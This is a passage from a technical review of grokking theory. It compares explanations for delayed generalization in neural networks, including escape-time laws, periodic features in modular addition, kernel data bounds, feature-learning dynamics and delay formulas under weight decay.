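to the loss. Near c = 0, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so ignoring the feature is a local minimum for every positive λ. Random differences between small batches of training data supply the noise, with an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate η divided by the batch size B.

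Ersoy and Wiesner trapped a network by training it with weight decay so strong that it lost the weaker of two features. After they reduced the weight decay λ to 0.32, the network took about 5,500 epochs to recover the feature, whereas a randomly initialized network learned both in about ten. In a separate set of runs with five learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time was almost exactly linear in B/η, as the Arrhenius law predicts.

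The barrier height fits less well. The slope implies a barrier of 0.15, but Ersoy and Wiesner calculate 0.003. Putting their settings into the loss formula, with S = 0.8, gives about 0.028. They attribute the mismatch with the slope to the network's 170 dimensions, but in their formula the correction for dimension changes only the prefactor τ₀, which cannot alter the slope. The loss formula also gives the escaped state a higher loss than the trapped one for any λ above about 0.295. The escape at λ = 0.32 makes sense if the feature was somewhat stronger in the sampled data, with S at about 0.86 instead of 0.8.

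These runs had no marked gap between training and test error. To produce one, Ersoy and Wiesner trained another trapped network on only 25 examples, with λ = 0.0025. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell close to it. But the batch size was 64, so unless they drew examples with replacement, every batch contained the whole training set and there was no batch noise to drive the escape. The random start in the earlier runs is also a problem for the theory, because networks that grok normally start from random weights without first being trapped.

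Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, looked for an Arrhenius law in ordinary grokking runs. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The logarithm of their delay correlated weakly with the estimated change in free energy, in the predicted direction. A second test, on the toy network of Chen and colleagues, was inconclusive. An Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier, which cannot be determined from the difference in free energy between the start and the end. Lakkapragada leaves measuring the barrier to future work. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports no entropy barrier in transformers trained on arithmetic.

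## Which features emerge in modular addition, and from how much data

Rubin and colleagues analyzed modular addition at equilibrium and found that each specialised neuron's weights form waves of a single frequency. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent learn similar waves. Theorists can derive why these features solve the task and roughly how many examples they require, but have had less success deriving how long they take to appear.

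### Addition by angles

Place the numbers 0 to p − 1 evenly around a clock face, so that a sits at the angle 2πa/p. Adding two numbers modulo p then means adding their angles, because a full turn changes nothing. A network can add angles by multiplying waves:

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used this identity to write down weights for the two-layer network that Rubin and colleagues later analyzed, whose hidden neurons square their input. A neuron with frequency k gives the first number a the weight cos(2πka/p + φ) and the second number b the weight cos(2πkb/p + ψ). Its output weight for the answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ). Squaring the sum of the first two weights produces their product, and multiplying by the third then gives, among other terms,

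½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This term is largest when c is the correct answer.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the cosine with k = 1 is −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81 for the answers 0 to 4, so the correct answer, 2, scores highest. Adding the cosine for k = 2 raises the correct answer's score to 2 and brings every other score to −0.5. One frequency would be enough in principle for any modulus, but when p = 97 the correct answer would score only 0.002 above the next highest. With all 48 frequencies, it scores 48 and every other answer scores −0.5.

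The other terms in the expansion all depend on the phases φ and ψ, so they mostly cancel across neurons if the phases are random. With N neurons spread over all the frequencies, the correct output is about N/2 and the remaining noise is about √N. For 500 neurons, these are about 250 and 22.

Gromov trained such networks on about half of the addition table, using plain gradient descent on a squared loss without weight decay. The networks fitted the training pairs before their weights became periodic, and their test loss peaked just before they generalized. In a run with the AdamW optimizer, the weights' concentration on single frequencies rose slowly from the start of training, then faster as the network generalized.

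Researchers disagree about how closely trained networks match the formula. Gromov found that their phases approximately satisfy the required relation, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) describes trained networks as finding similar solutions. Mohamadi and colleagues write that, in their experience, gradient descent did not find this solution. There is less disagreement that networks use periodic features, and this is not limited to this architecture. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found strong evidence that a one-layer transformer adds by combining waves through trigonometric identities.

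Gromov's weights explain the features but not the delay before generalization or the amount of data needed. With a change to the first layer, they also work for functions such as a² + b². For a³ + ab² + b, Gromov knows of no such solution, and networks did not generalize even when trained on 90% of the table.

### Why fixed features need a constant share of the table

Relabeling the numbers does not change how a network trains if its inputs are separate symbols and its initial weights are random. Before training, such a network is therefore no better suited to the real addition table than to a scrambled one. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) use this symmetry in *Why Do You Grok?* to show that a lazy network must train on a large part of the table to generalize.

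A kernel method's similarity function is fixed before training, and its predictor is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training example. If n is small, these functions cannot approximate all the scrambled tables at once. By symmetry, the method then does equally badly on average for each table, including the real addition table. A network that learns features has the same symmetry, but it can adapt its features to the table it is trained on.

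Mohamadi and colleagues study two versions of the task. In the regression version, the model receives one of the p³ triples (a, b, c) and should output p if a + b = c modulo p and 0 otherwise. In the classification version, it receives one of the p² pairs (a, b) and predicts a + b modulo p. The theorem covers any kernel method with the relabelling symmetry. For some constant C, if such a method is trained on fewer than Cp³ triples or Cp² pairs, its expected squared test error is at least half that of a function that always outputs zero.

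They also prove that the same kind of kernel can fit the training data perfectly. In the regression version, about n/p hidden neurons are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. A lazy network can therefore memorize the training examples while its squared error on the rest stays high, as in the first phase of grokking.

The lower bound does not rule out high accuracy. With p = 97, a function that outputs 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others classifies every pair correctly, but its squared error in the regression version is still 98% of the zero function's. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a lower bound on classification error as an open problem. The theorem gives no value for C, so the required share of the table could be small.

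### What a network with small weights needs

For a network that has left the lazy regime, they bound the error using its largest absolute weight. They choose this measure because AdamW tends to favor solutions that keep it small. In the regression version, take a quadratic network with at least 8p hidden neurons that fits its training triples exactly. If its largest weight is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, then with high probability its test error, as a fraction of the zero function's, is at most of order

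(p²/n) log³ n

plus a smaller term. Slightly more than p² triples are therefore enough, which is a vanishing share of p³. To show that such networks exist, Mohamadi and colleagues construct one from waves, with phases that cancel the unwanted terms exactly.

For classification, the bound requires on the order of p^(5/3) pairs, up to logarithmic factors. It assumes a width proportional to p and a large margin relative to the size of the weights. At p = 97, p^(5/3) is about 2,050 pairs, or 22% of the table. The share falls as p^(−1/3), so it reaches 10% at p = 1,000. Over the moduli used in most grokking experiments, a decline this slow is hard to distinguish from a constant share.

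The proof does not show that gradient descent finds a network with these properties. Mohamadi and colleagues cite a theorem that training without regularization increases the margin, but the theorem measures weights by their Euclidean length and guarantees only a point that satisfies first-order conditions. They also use a theorem about the minimizer of the regularized loss, which training may not reach.

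The evidence for this step is experimental. The bound requires that the largest weight not grow with p, and this held in trained networks when a small penalty was applied to that weight. Without the penalty, a few weights did grow in the regression task. The regression runs used only 4p hidden neurons, half the width in the theorem. The NTK changed little before the networks fitted their training data and much more afterwards. Smaller initial weights removed the gap between training and test accuracy but slowed learning. These results support a transition out of lazy training. The theorems bound the amount of data needed but give no formula for the delay.

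### Li₂: from a leftover error to a feature

In *Li2*, Tian (2026) derives the features from gradient descent. The framework, which first appeared as *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), divides the training of a two-layer network into lazy, independent and interactive stages.

In the lazy stage, the hidden weights are still random and the output layer fits the data by ridge regression. Weight decay λ prevents an exact fit, and the leftover error sends a signal G back to the hidden layer. Let F contain the hidden activations and Y the correct answers, with one row per training example and the mean of each column subtracted. In a wide network with random features,

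G ∝ λYYᵀF

The column of G that trains a neuron depends only on that neuron's own activations, so in this independent stage each neuron can learn a feature without coordinating with the others. λ sets the strength of this training signal and so acts as a learning rate for the features. The signal vanishes as the network becomes infinitely wide, so the network stays in lazy training.

The hidden layer receives a similar signal at the start of training, before the output layer has fitted the data. This early signal does not require weight decay, but large initial output weights hide it in noise. When Tian tested this by starting the output weights at zero, networks learned features sooner for p = 41, 89 and 127.

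### The energy of a neuron

In the independent stage, each neuron's weights w follow gradient ascent on

E(w) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

where X contains the inputs and σ is the activation function. For the full addition table, we can compute E by adding up the neuron's activations over all pairs with the same answer. This gives one total per answer, and E is half the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. A neuron therefore moves toward features whose totals differ as much as possible between answers. Tian fixes the length of w at 1, as a stand-in for weight decay.

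Consider a neuron that squares its input and has a wave of frequency k in each half of its weights. Its total for the answer c is

1 + cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ)

so its energy is p/4. (Tian prints p/16, because the proof drops a factor of 2.) Dividing the weights equally between two frequencies would halve the energy, so each neuron specialises in one. A neuron tuned to a single pair of numbers has an energy of only about ½. For squared activations, odd p and the full table, Tian proves that single-frequency waves are the only local maxima.

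The theorem also restricts φ + ψ to 0 or 180 degrees, but the energy is the same for every choice of phases. Tian next shows that 2(p − 1) such neurons, or 192 for p = 97, can reproduce the whole table. Tian proves this only for complex-valued weights and states that no equivalent exists for real weights at these maxima. The restriction on the phases appears to be the reason, since Gromov's solution uses real weights with arbitrary phases.

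### From the full table to a sample

With only n random pairs, the energy function becomes noisy, but Tian proves that its periodic local maxima remain with high probability if n is at least of order p log p. For groups other than modular addition, the required number of pairs also grows with the square of the feature's dimension. With many fewer random pairs, some numbers would never appear in the first or second position, and the network could not learn their weights.

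| Result | Number of pairs | At p = 97, without constants or logarithmic corrections | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel bound of Mohamadi and colleagues | Cp² | a fixed share of 9,409 | with fewer, the squared error stays high |
| Small-weight bound of Mohamadi and colleagues | p^(5/3) | 2,050 | enough for high accuracy if training finds a suitable network |
| Tian's energy theorem | p log p | 440 | enough for periodic maxima to survive |

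In Tian's experiments on many moduli p, the share of the table needed for generalization fell roughly as (log p)/p. The theorem gives the shape of this curve but not its constant. At p = 127, p log p is about 615 pairs, but with 3,225 training pairs the outcome still depended on the learning rate. With the Adam optimizer, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to periodic features, while 0.005 led to features that had much higher energy and did not generalize.

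Neurons can therefore miss the periodic maxima even when those maxima still exist. With 3,225 pairs, a neuron tuned to a single training pair has an expected energy of about 6.6, compared with about 1.4 for a periodic one. On the full table, the periodic neuron has the higher energy. According to Tian, small steps keep a neuron in the region that leads to a periodic maximum, whereas large steps carry it to a higher maximum.

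### Supplying the missing features

Neurons that learn independently may duplicate each other's frequencies. As the hidden weights change, the approximations behind the independent stage fail and the neurons begin to interact. Tian proves that neurons with similar activations push each other apart. For squared activations, once the network has learned some frequencies, the signal changes so that only the missing frequencies remain local maxima. If a network had learned k = 1 in addition modulo 5, its remaining neurons would then move toward k = 2. Tian also finds, in a simplified model, that Muon, an optimizer that equalizes update size across directions, covers all the features with fewer neurons.

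In a run on 40% of the addition table modulo 71, the output weights changed before the hidden weights. The network grokked with weight decay λ = 0.0002 but not with λ = 0. Gromov's networks, however, generalized without weight decay. Tian attributes this to a large learning rate, which strengthens the early signal, and concludes that weight decay is sufficient but not necessary to start feature learning.

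The prediction for the output scale α is more doubtful. Tian expects a moderately larger α to speed up grokking and cites Kumar and colleagues in support, but they found that a larger α slowed it. They lowered the learning rate as α grew, so the two analyses compare different training runs. Li₂ predicts which features emerge and how the data requirement grows with p. It implies slower feature learning when λ is small, but Tian does not derive how long any stage lasts.

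### A formula for the transition time

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, start from the same leftover error and derive a transition time. They use a squared loss, weight decay included in the loss, and networks without biases. The strength Λ of the NTK along some direction of the outputs determines how quickly the network corrects errors in that direction. If the kernel stays fixed during the initial fit of a two-layer network, they prove that the fraction of the target left unlearned is

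2λ′/(Λ + 2λ′)

where λ′ is λ divided by a constant from the loss. This fraction is about 1% when Λ is a hundred times 2λ′, but one half when the two are equal. The error is therefore largest, relative to the target, in directions that the current features represent poorly.

The remaining error can then change the kernel. For one periodic direction with target size y, let e be the part not yet learned. Pracher and colleagues approximate the dynamics by

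de/dt = −(Λ + 2λ′)e + 2λ′y

dΛ/dt = κe − 2λ′Λ

The error strengthens the kernel through a coupling κ, which they assume to be positive and constant after the fit, while weight decay weakens it. Once e has settled, both effects on Λ are proportional to λ′, so weight decay sets the pace of feature learning. If weight decay is weak, the number of steps for Λ to grow from Λ₀ to the value Λ_g at which the network generalizes is

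(1/(4ηλ)) ln[(κy − Λ₀²)/(κy − Λ_g²)]

The full formula also covers stronger weight decay. Above a critical λ, Λ levels off before reaching Λ_g and the network never generalizes. As λ approaches this critical value from below, the waiting time grows logarithmically.

The assumption about κ is hard to reconcile with the initial fit. If κ had its later value from the start and the network's output began at zero, the fit alone would raise Λ² by about 2κy. Λ would then exceed its final value of √(κy), and weight decay would shrink it. The slow growth therefore requires the coupling to be weaker during the fit than afterwards, which the theory does not derive.

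In the equations, Λ grows fastest at the beginning of the slow stage and has no plateau. Pracher and colleagues attribute the sudden rise in accuracy to the decision thresholds of individual examples. If the predicted class changes at similar values of Λ for many held-out examples, accuracy can rise sharply while the kernel grows smoothly.

### Testing the timescale

Researchers trained 7,560 small ReLU networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of η and λ. Every network started from the same weights and trained on the same 368 of the 529 pairs. Among networks that ended above 90% accuracy on both training and held-out pairs, the step at which held-out accuracy first reached 10% was approximately proportional to 1/(ηλ). In a further 1,890 runs, small transformers, which do not satisfy the theory's assumptions, showed the same scaling for the step at which held-out accuracy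 reached 80%.

The fit to the boundary between memorization and grokking is weaker evidence. Pracher and colleagues inferred Λ₀, Λ_g and κy from the boundary itself rather than measuring them in these runs, and they also fitted a factor that multiplies the predicted time by about 25. In the fitted solution, Λ grows by only 0.03% between memorization and generalization, which is very little for the emergence of a new feature. They accept that the fit tests how the time depends on η and λ, not how much the kernel grows. The fitted critical value of λ, 0.0007, is also the upper end of the range they used for the fit.

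As they acknowledge, the 1/(ηλ) scaling cannot show that weight decay works through feature learning, since Xu et al. and Kim obtain it in models with fixed features. More specific evidence comes from a network learning addition modulo 97, where the kernel's periodic structure kept strengthening long after the network had fitted its training data.

Pracher and colleagues also changed the kernel directly. They trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97, with the same initial weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had a penalty that pulled its kernel toward that of a previously trained network. These networks reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. The theory predicts a shorter delay when Λ starts higher. But the penalty gives the network information about the task's structure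 and affects many frequencies at once, so the result does not test the equation for a single direction.

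## Whether late generalization requires new features

Linear models can generalize late although their features never change, so a delay alone does not show that a network has learned new features. But on modular addition and the quadratic teacher task, kernel methods that rely on the network's initial features fail with the usual amounts of training data, so a network that succeeds must have changed its features at some point. Researchers disagree about when this change happens and whether it explains the delay.

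According to Kumar and colleagues, a network first fits its training data with its initial features and generalizes late because it starts to change them late. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) argue that the features improve from the start but take time to become good enough to generalize. The features may also change without determining when the network generalizes, and the delay may be the time weight decay takes to remove the random initial weights, as in ridge regression.

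### Changing only the output scale

A larger output scale α keeps a network in lazy training for longer. If late feature learning causes the delay in generalization, changing α should change the length of the delay even when the data, the architecture and the size of the initial weights stay the same. Kumar and colleagues tested this prediction on four tasks.

| Task | Network and training | Effect of α |
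|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 23, 90% of pairs | two layers, 100 hidden units, plain gradient descent, no weight decay | delay grew continuously with α |
| Handwritten digits | initial weights enlarged to produce grokking | delay vanished at α = 0.0001 |
| Modular addition | one-layer transformer, AdamW with weight decay | delay vanished at α = 0.15 and grew with α |
| Imitating a teacher network | two hidden layers of 100 units, student's initial weight norm doubled | small α removed the delay in accuracy, large α lengthened it |

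The teacher-network task adds little, because its delay appears only at some of the error thresholds used to define accuracy.

The transformer result is hard to interpret. The network's loss soon stopped matching that of its linearised version, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to weight decay, but the network still grokked. They conclude that a transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient to cause the delay but not necessary for it.

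Weight decay also complicates the role of α. At α = 0.5, raising λ from 1 to 5 removed the transformer's delay, and raising α to 1.4 then restored it. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as laziness offsetting weight decay. But their standard procedure divides the learning rate η by α², and weight decay shrinks the weights at a rate of ηλ. If they followed that procedure here, raising α slowed the shrinking by a factor of 7.8, more than enough to cancel the fivefold increase in λ. The same slowdown would also restore the delay in a ridge model with fixed features.

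The two-layer network on addition modulo 23 avoids this problem, because it had no weight decay and its weight norm grew during training. However, its delay was modest. In one such run, training accuracy became perfect after about 2,000 epochs, and test accuracy rose after 3,000 to 4,000.

### Labels taken from the initial kernel

The output scale controls how quickly the features change. Kumar and colleagues also wanted to vary how much the features need to change, so they kept the two-layer network from the polynomial task, gave it random Gaussian inputs, and used an eigenvector of the initial NTK matrix as the labels. A lazy network easily learns an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue.

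With the first eigenvector as labels, the training and test losses fell together. With the 70th, the test loss fell later than the training loss, and with the 100th the network never generalized. As the amount of data increased, the network could learn harder labels, at first with a delay and then, with still more data, without one.

The delay appeared where the initial features were poor but there was enough data to learn better ones, as Kumar and colleagues predict. It could also have another explanation, because a lazy network also learns eigenvectors with small eigenvalues slowly. A kernel regression on the 70th eigenvector would show whether the initial features could eventually have produced the same test loss.

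### A kernel machine that learns features

Mallinar and colleagues reproduced grokking without a neural network. Their recursive feature machine first fits the training data exactly by kernel regression, with a kernel such as

k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²

where M starts as the identity matrix. It then differentiates the fitted predictor f with respect to its inputs and averages over the training examples:

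G = mean of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

Input directions that strongly affect the output have a large weight in G. The machine replaces M with the square root of G and fits the data again.

For modular addition, x has 2p entries, with a 1 marking the first number and another marking the second. When M is the identity, the kernel depends only on the number of positions in which two pairs agree. Two different pairs with the same sum agree in neither position, so a new pair has zero similarity to every training pair that shares its answer. For p = 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight iterations and then rose sharply to 100%. The test loss was also flat at first, so the late rise is not an artefact of using accuracy as the measure.

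M changed steadily during this time, approaching a block-circulant pattern, in which the entry linking a first number a to a second number b depends only on a − b, or in a variant only on a + b. Its distance from this pattern fell almost linearly over the first ten iterations. Two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) have the same sum exactly when a − b′ = a′ − b, so in the a − b version the two entries linking such pairs are equal. On average, this makes the kernel value larger for these pairs than for pairs with different sums.

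Every iteration solves the regression exactly, so neither a slow fit nor slowly shrinking weights can cause this delay. Only M changes between iterations. Mallinar and colleagues do not derive how many iterations the change takes.

They also tested the block-circulant pattern on its own by filling a matrix of that form with random numbers and keeping it fixed. An ordinary Gaussian kernel with these features generalized better than the machine that had to learn its own. Two-layer networks trained on 17.5% of the table reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs when a random matrix of this kind transformed their inputs, but failed to reach it in 3,000 epochs without the transformation. The random matrix reflects the cyclic structure of the task but contains none of the held-out answers, so this is strong evidence that a lack of suitable features impedes generalization in networks.

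The evidence against an initial lazy phase is weaker. In two-layer networks trained on half the table, the similarity between the current and final features rose almost linearly from the start for all four arithmetic operations. The block-circulant pattern emerged early for multiplication and division but later for addition and subtraction. Mohamadi and colleagues, who studied addition, found that the NTK hardly changed before the network had fitted its data. These findings may be compatible, because Mohamadi and colleagues measured the absolute size of the change in the kernel, and an early change can look negligible next to the later growth but still improve the features.

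Mallinar and colleagues conclude more broadly that no general explanation of grokking can depend on the size of the weights or anything else specific to neural networks. This would follow if grokking had a single cause, but the delays in linear models suggest that it has several. In their own experiments, a network trained by stochastic gradient descent on 40% of the addition table grokked with weight decay but not without regularization. A penalty on the trace of G, which limits how strongly the output depends on the inputs, also led to grokking, so weight decay may act partly through the features.

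### Gaussian processes and a four-weight regression

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports delayed generalization in two kinds of simple model, one of which has fixed features. The other, a Gaussian process, predicts from similarities between inputs, as kernel regression does, but training can adjust its kernel. In one experiment, the input contained three bits and 37 random numbers, and the label was the parity of the three bits. During training, the kernel became more sensitive to the bits and less sensitive to the random numbers. This is a simple form of feature learning, so the Gaussian process's delay is not evidence against the view that late generalization requires new features.

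The other model was a linear regression with four fixed inputs, x, x², x³ and sin(100x), and only two training points. The correct class depended on the sign of x, but nearly all the initial weight was on the other three inputs. Validation accuracy was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and had caught up by about epoch 2,000. Without weight decay, the model did not grok in a million epochs. With four weights and two examples, γ is 2, and weight decay has to shrink the weights along directions that the training data do not constrain, as in ridge regression.

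Removing the complexity penalty also eliminated grokking in the Gaussian processes. Miller, O'Neill and Bui propose that a model first finds a complex solution that fits the data and that regularization then moves it toward a simpler one. This explanation applies to both of their models, whether or not the features change, but they acknowledge that other models grok without a penalty.

### Linearising every step

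A lazy approximation linearises a network once, at its initial weights. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, linearise it again at every training step and add up the changes:

f_T(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ_t ∇f_{t−1}(x)·(w_t − w_{t−1})

The gradients can now change, so the sum can approximate a network that learns features. On a handwritten-digit task with a small learning rate, the sum was orders of magnitude more accurate than a single linearisation.

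With a squared loss, every training step adds a linear combination of the training labels y to the prediction. The final prediction therefore has the form s(x)·y + c(x), where c(x) comes from the initial network. Jeffares and colleagues define the effective number of parameters as n times the average of ‖s(x)‖². This number is smaller when predictions average over more labels. One can compute it separately for training and test inputs without using test labels.

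They applied this measure to the polynomial task of Kumar and colleagues, where the weight norm grows, and to a digit task with large initial weights, where earlier work attributes grokking to a shrinking norm. In both, the effective numbers of parameters for training and test inputs diverged as the test error fell late in training. In further experiments, when generalization began later, the two numbers also diverged later.

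The measure can help distinguish feature learning from the shrinking of initial weights. In ridge regression, s(x) stops changing once the student has fitted its data, while c(x) continues to change. But s(x) can keep changing even with fixed features if some directions are slow to learn, as in the linear model of Levi and colleagues. The separation that Jeffares and colleagues found is therefore consistent with late feature learning but does not establish it.

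### Grokked and steadily trained networks

Grokking might also lead to features that ordinary training does not produce. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, tested this by changing only the scale of the initial weights. They classed a run as grokking if the delay between fitting and generalizing was longer than the time taken to fit. They counted a model as having fit the data when its training accuracy came within 5% of its maximum, and as having generalized when its test accuracy did the same.

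One task was addition modulo 113, with 70% of the pairs used for training. In both grokked and steadily trained networks, most hidden neurons responded mainly to waves of a single frequency. A measure of this concentration is about 0.5 for a neuron that combines the sine and cosine of one frequency. It averaged 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady training.

The other task was to classify 16 × 16 grids of up and down spins, a standard model of a magnet, as ordered or disordered. The training set of 300 grids included ordered grids that could be classified correctly by their energy but not by their overall magnetization. In both kinds of network, every neuron in the final layer closely tracked the energy. On these two tasks, the initial scale affected when the networks learned their features but not which features they learned.

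The networks did differ in how compactly they stored the features. For modular addition, networks trained steadily from small initial weights kept working after more of their weights were removed. This advantage disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, so it is not a general benefit of avoiding grokking.

In modular addition, the periodic features developed during the plateau, before test accuracy rose, as Mallinar and colleagues would expect. Manning-Coe and colleagues found no sign of such early development in the magnet task. Whether features improve gradually may therefore depend on the task, although a measure chosen by hand could miss early changes.

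### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most basic test compares a network with the best predictor that its initial features allow. Kumar and colleagues did this for the polynomial task, where networks that stayed close to the kernel solution kept a high test loss. For modular addition, the first iteration of the recursive feature machine is a similar test, although its kernel is not a network's NTK. These results show that generalization requires better features, but they do not show when those features begin to form.

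Repeating the kernel regression with the NTK from later checkpoints would show when the features become good enough to generalize, but not necessarily when they start to improve. For example, the recursive feature machine's test accuracy stayed flat while its feature matrix M was already approaching the useful pattern, even though the predictor was refit at every iteration.

Another approach is to supply the features in advance. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small, weak model until it performed somewhat better than chance, then used its embeddings to initialize a larger one. They proved that this removes the delay on an exclusive-or task where normal training always generalizes late, and found the same effect in fully connected networks and transformers on other tasks. But starting a linear student close to its teacher's weights would also remove the delay,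 so removing it through initialization does not prove that feature learning is the slow step. The random block-circulant matrices are better evidence because they did not come from a trained model.

The most direct test would freeze the features just after memorization and continue training the linearised network. This network should generalize when the full network does if the delay is only the time weight decay takes to shrink the initial weights, but not if new features are necessary. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* reports a similar test for one layer, in which holding the embeddings fixed suppressed grokking.

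Kim came close to testing whether a whole network needs new features to generalize late. In a run on addition modulo 17, Kim identified the free directions at step 2,000 and found that the weights along them shrank too slowly to account for the later fall in test loss. But Kim froze these directions only for measurement, and the network kept changing its features. The result therefore shows that the features changed during the delay, but not that the network would have failed to generalize without that change.

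## What sets the length of the delay

The solvable models also differ on how long the delay lasts and how it changes with the training settings. The table gives each model's formula for the delay, measured in training steps, and shows the effect of changing one setting.

| Model | Steps | Weaker weight decay | Larger initial weights | More examples | Stronger signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering of embeddings | 1/(ημ₃) | not in the law | not in the law | shorter; infinite if too few | not in the law |
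| Linear regression without weight decay, γ < 1 | ln[1/(1−√γ)] / [2η(1−√γ)²] | not in the law | longer, up to this value | shorter; infinite at γ = 1 | longer, up to this value |
| Ridge regression, γ > 1 | ln(L₀/c) / (2ηλ) | longer, without limit | longer, as ln s | slightly shorter | longer, then infinite |
| Diagonal linear network, γ > 1, large s | 2 ln(s) / (ηλ) | longer, without limit | longer, as ln s | not in the law | not in the law |
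| Weak core feature, γ < 1 | ln[θ_c/(θ₀(1−θ_c))] / (2ηεq) | shorter | shorter, if on the core feature | shorter; infinite at γ = 1 | shorter, about as 1/ε |

Here μ₃ is the decay rate of the slowest-decaying disorder in the embeddings. In ridge regression, L₀ is the part of the initial test loss that comes from weights the data do not constrain, and c is the test loss at which the model counts as having generalized. In the last row, ε is the size of the core feature, q is the share of the labels that the nuisance inputs cannot fit, and the core coefficient must grow from θ₀ to θ_c. Constant factors depend on how each paper scales its loss.

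The formula for linear regression gives the delay itself. The others give the time from the start of training, so to get the delay we have to subtract the time the model takes to fit its data, which is usually much shorter. All five times are inversely proportional to the learning rate η, so we cannot distinguish the models by changing it.

A stronger signal shortens the delay in learning a core feature but lengthens the delay in ridge regression, where the student never learns the part of the teacher vector that lies outside the span of its training examples. In the default experiment of Xu and colleagues, if the teacher vector were more than about 3.3 times as long, the test loss would never fall to 0.01.

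### What happens as weight decay goes to zero

The laws for the delay conflict most over the effect of weight decay. In ridge regression and the diagonal network, the delay grows as 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay strength, and at λ = 0 the student stays at its first solution. In the model with a weak core feature, removing weight decay shortens the delay. The embedding theory and the linear regression model of Levi and colleagues predict a finite delay even without weight decay.

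The results for the linear models are compatible because they cover different cases. When γ is above 1, the data leave some random weights free and only weight decay can remove them, but there are no such weights when γ is below 1.

A network that learns features doesn't fit either case exactly, because the directions its data leave unconstrained change during training. If the network can also leave its first solution without weight decay, its delay should grow as 1/λ only until 1/(ηλ) is much longer than the time it would take to leave without weight decay. Reducing λ further should then have no effect on the delay.

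The laws also differ on whether larger initial weights lengthen or shorten the delay, because the effect depends on which weights are larger. Large random weights lengthen it because they take longer to shrink, whereas a large initial weight on the useful feature shortens it because that weight has less far to grow. Multiplying all the initial weights by a constant changes both, so it doesn't isolate either effect.

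### Grokking while the weight norm rises

Grokking needs neither weight decay nor a shrinking weight norm. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with the weight decay λ set to zero. The network fitted its training pairs first and generalized later, while the norm of its weights was rising. They saw the same behaviour for other moduli between 13 and 31.

They present this result as evidence against two earlier explanations. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argue that generalizing solutions have smaller weight norms than the large initial weights that produce grokking. Varma and colleagues argue that a network moves from a memorizing circuit to a generalizing one because the generalizing circuit achieves the same loss with smaller weights. Neither a falling weight norm nor pressure from weight decay toward small weights can have driven generalization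 in this run.

The result is weaker evidence against the claim that generalizing circuits are more efficient. That claim is about two circuits with equal training loss, but without weight decay the training loss keeps falling as the weights change, so the earlier and later networks don't have equal loss. A generalizing solution with smaller weights could also exist even if training didn't reach it.

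The network used a squared loss, so the result also counts against the remark by Boursier and colleagues that grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. It does not contradict the ridge theorem, which claims only that its conditions are sufficient for a delay. Those conditions probably don't hold here. Without biases, the network has 6,900 weights, but its 476 training pairs specify 10,948 output values. A linearised version generally could not match all of them, and the leftover error can keep changing the features even without weight decay.

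Kumar and colleagues' own account survives this test, as does the embedding theory, in which prediction errors pull the embeddings together.

### The ridge law in neural networks

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on two kinds of ReLU network. In the first, they fixed 10,000 random hidden units and trained only the output weights on 100 examples labelled by a single ReLU neuron. This is still ridge regression, except that the network can only approximate the neuron that labelled the examples. Reducing λ delayed generalization, using fewer examples made the network fit them sooner, and adding hidden units had little effect.

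Changing the initialization size mainly widened the gap between training and test loss and had little effect on the delay. This test differs from the one in the paper's linear model because it scaled the fixed hidden weights, not the trained output weights. Grokking also occurred with random cosine features, but only after careful tuning.

The second kind of network had 1,000 hidden units, and both layers were trained on 50 examples with η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.05. The fitting and generalization times changed with λ, sample size, width and initialization size in the same directions as in ridge regression, which the paper describes as a qualitative match.

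The teacher in that experiment was the zero function, however, so the network could generalize by shrinking its output, which weight decay alone would eventually do. The experiment shows that the timescale also applies to a nonlinear network, but not that it governs the learning of a useful feature.

The bounds for ridge regression with Gaussian features contain no fitted constants, and the times in the default experiment satisfy them. There is no comparable numerical prediction for the network experiments.

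### The norm-separation law under AdamW

Most grokking experiments use AdamW, which combines weight decay with a step size adapted to each weight. Three papers from 2026 propose laws for the delay under AdamW. They come from one small group in Hanoi and have overlapping authors, so they don't independently confirm one another.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, assume that a network generalizes when its squared weight norm V has fallen from V_mem, its value at memorization, to V_post, its value after generalization. If V shrinks at a rate r, the delay is

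(1/r) ln(V_mem/V_post)

Of the 293 runs, 258 were on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity, where the label is the parity of a few input bits. The modular networks were one-layer transformers. In ten runs on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the delay averaged 1,000 steps. The formula gave 1,251 steps, using norms measured after generalization and a rate fitted to the same runs. A version applied at memorization had a mean error of 34.6% over 60 runs.

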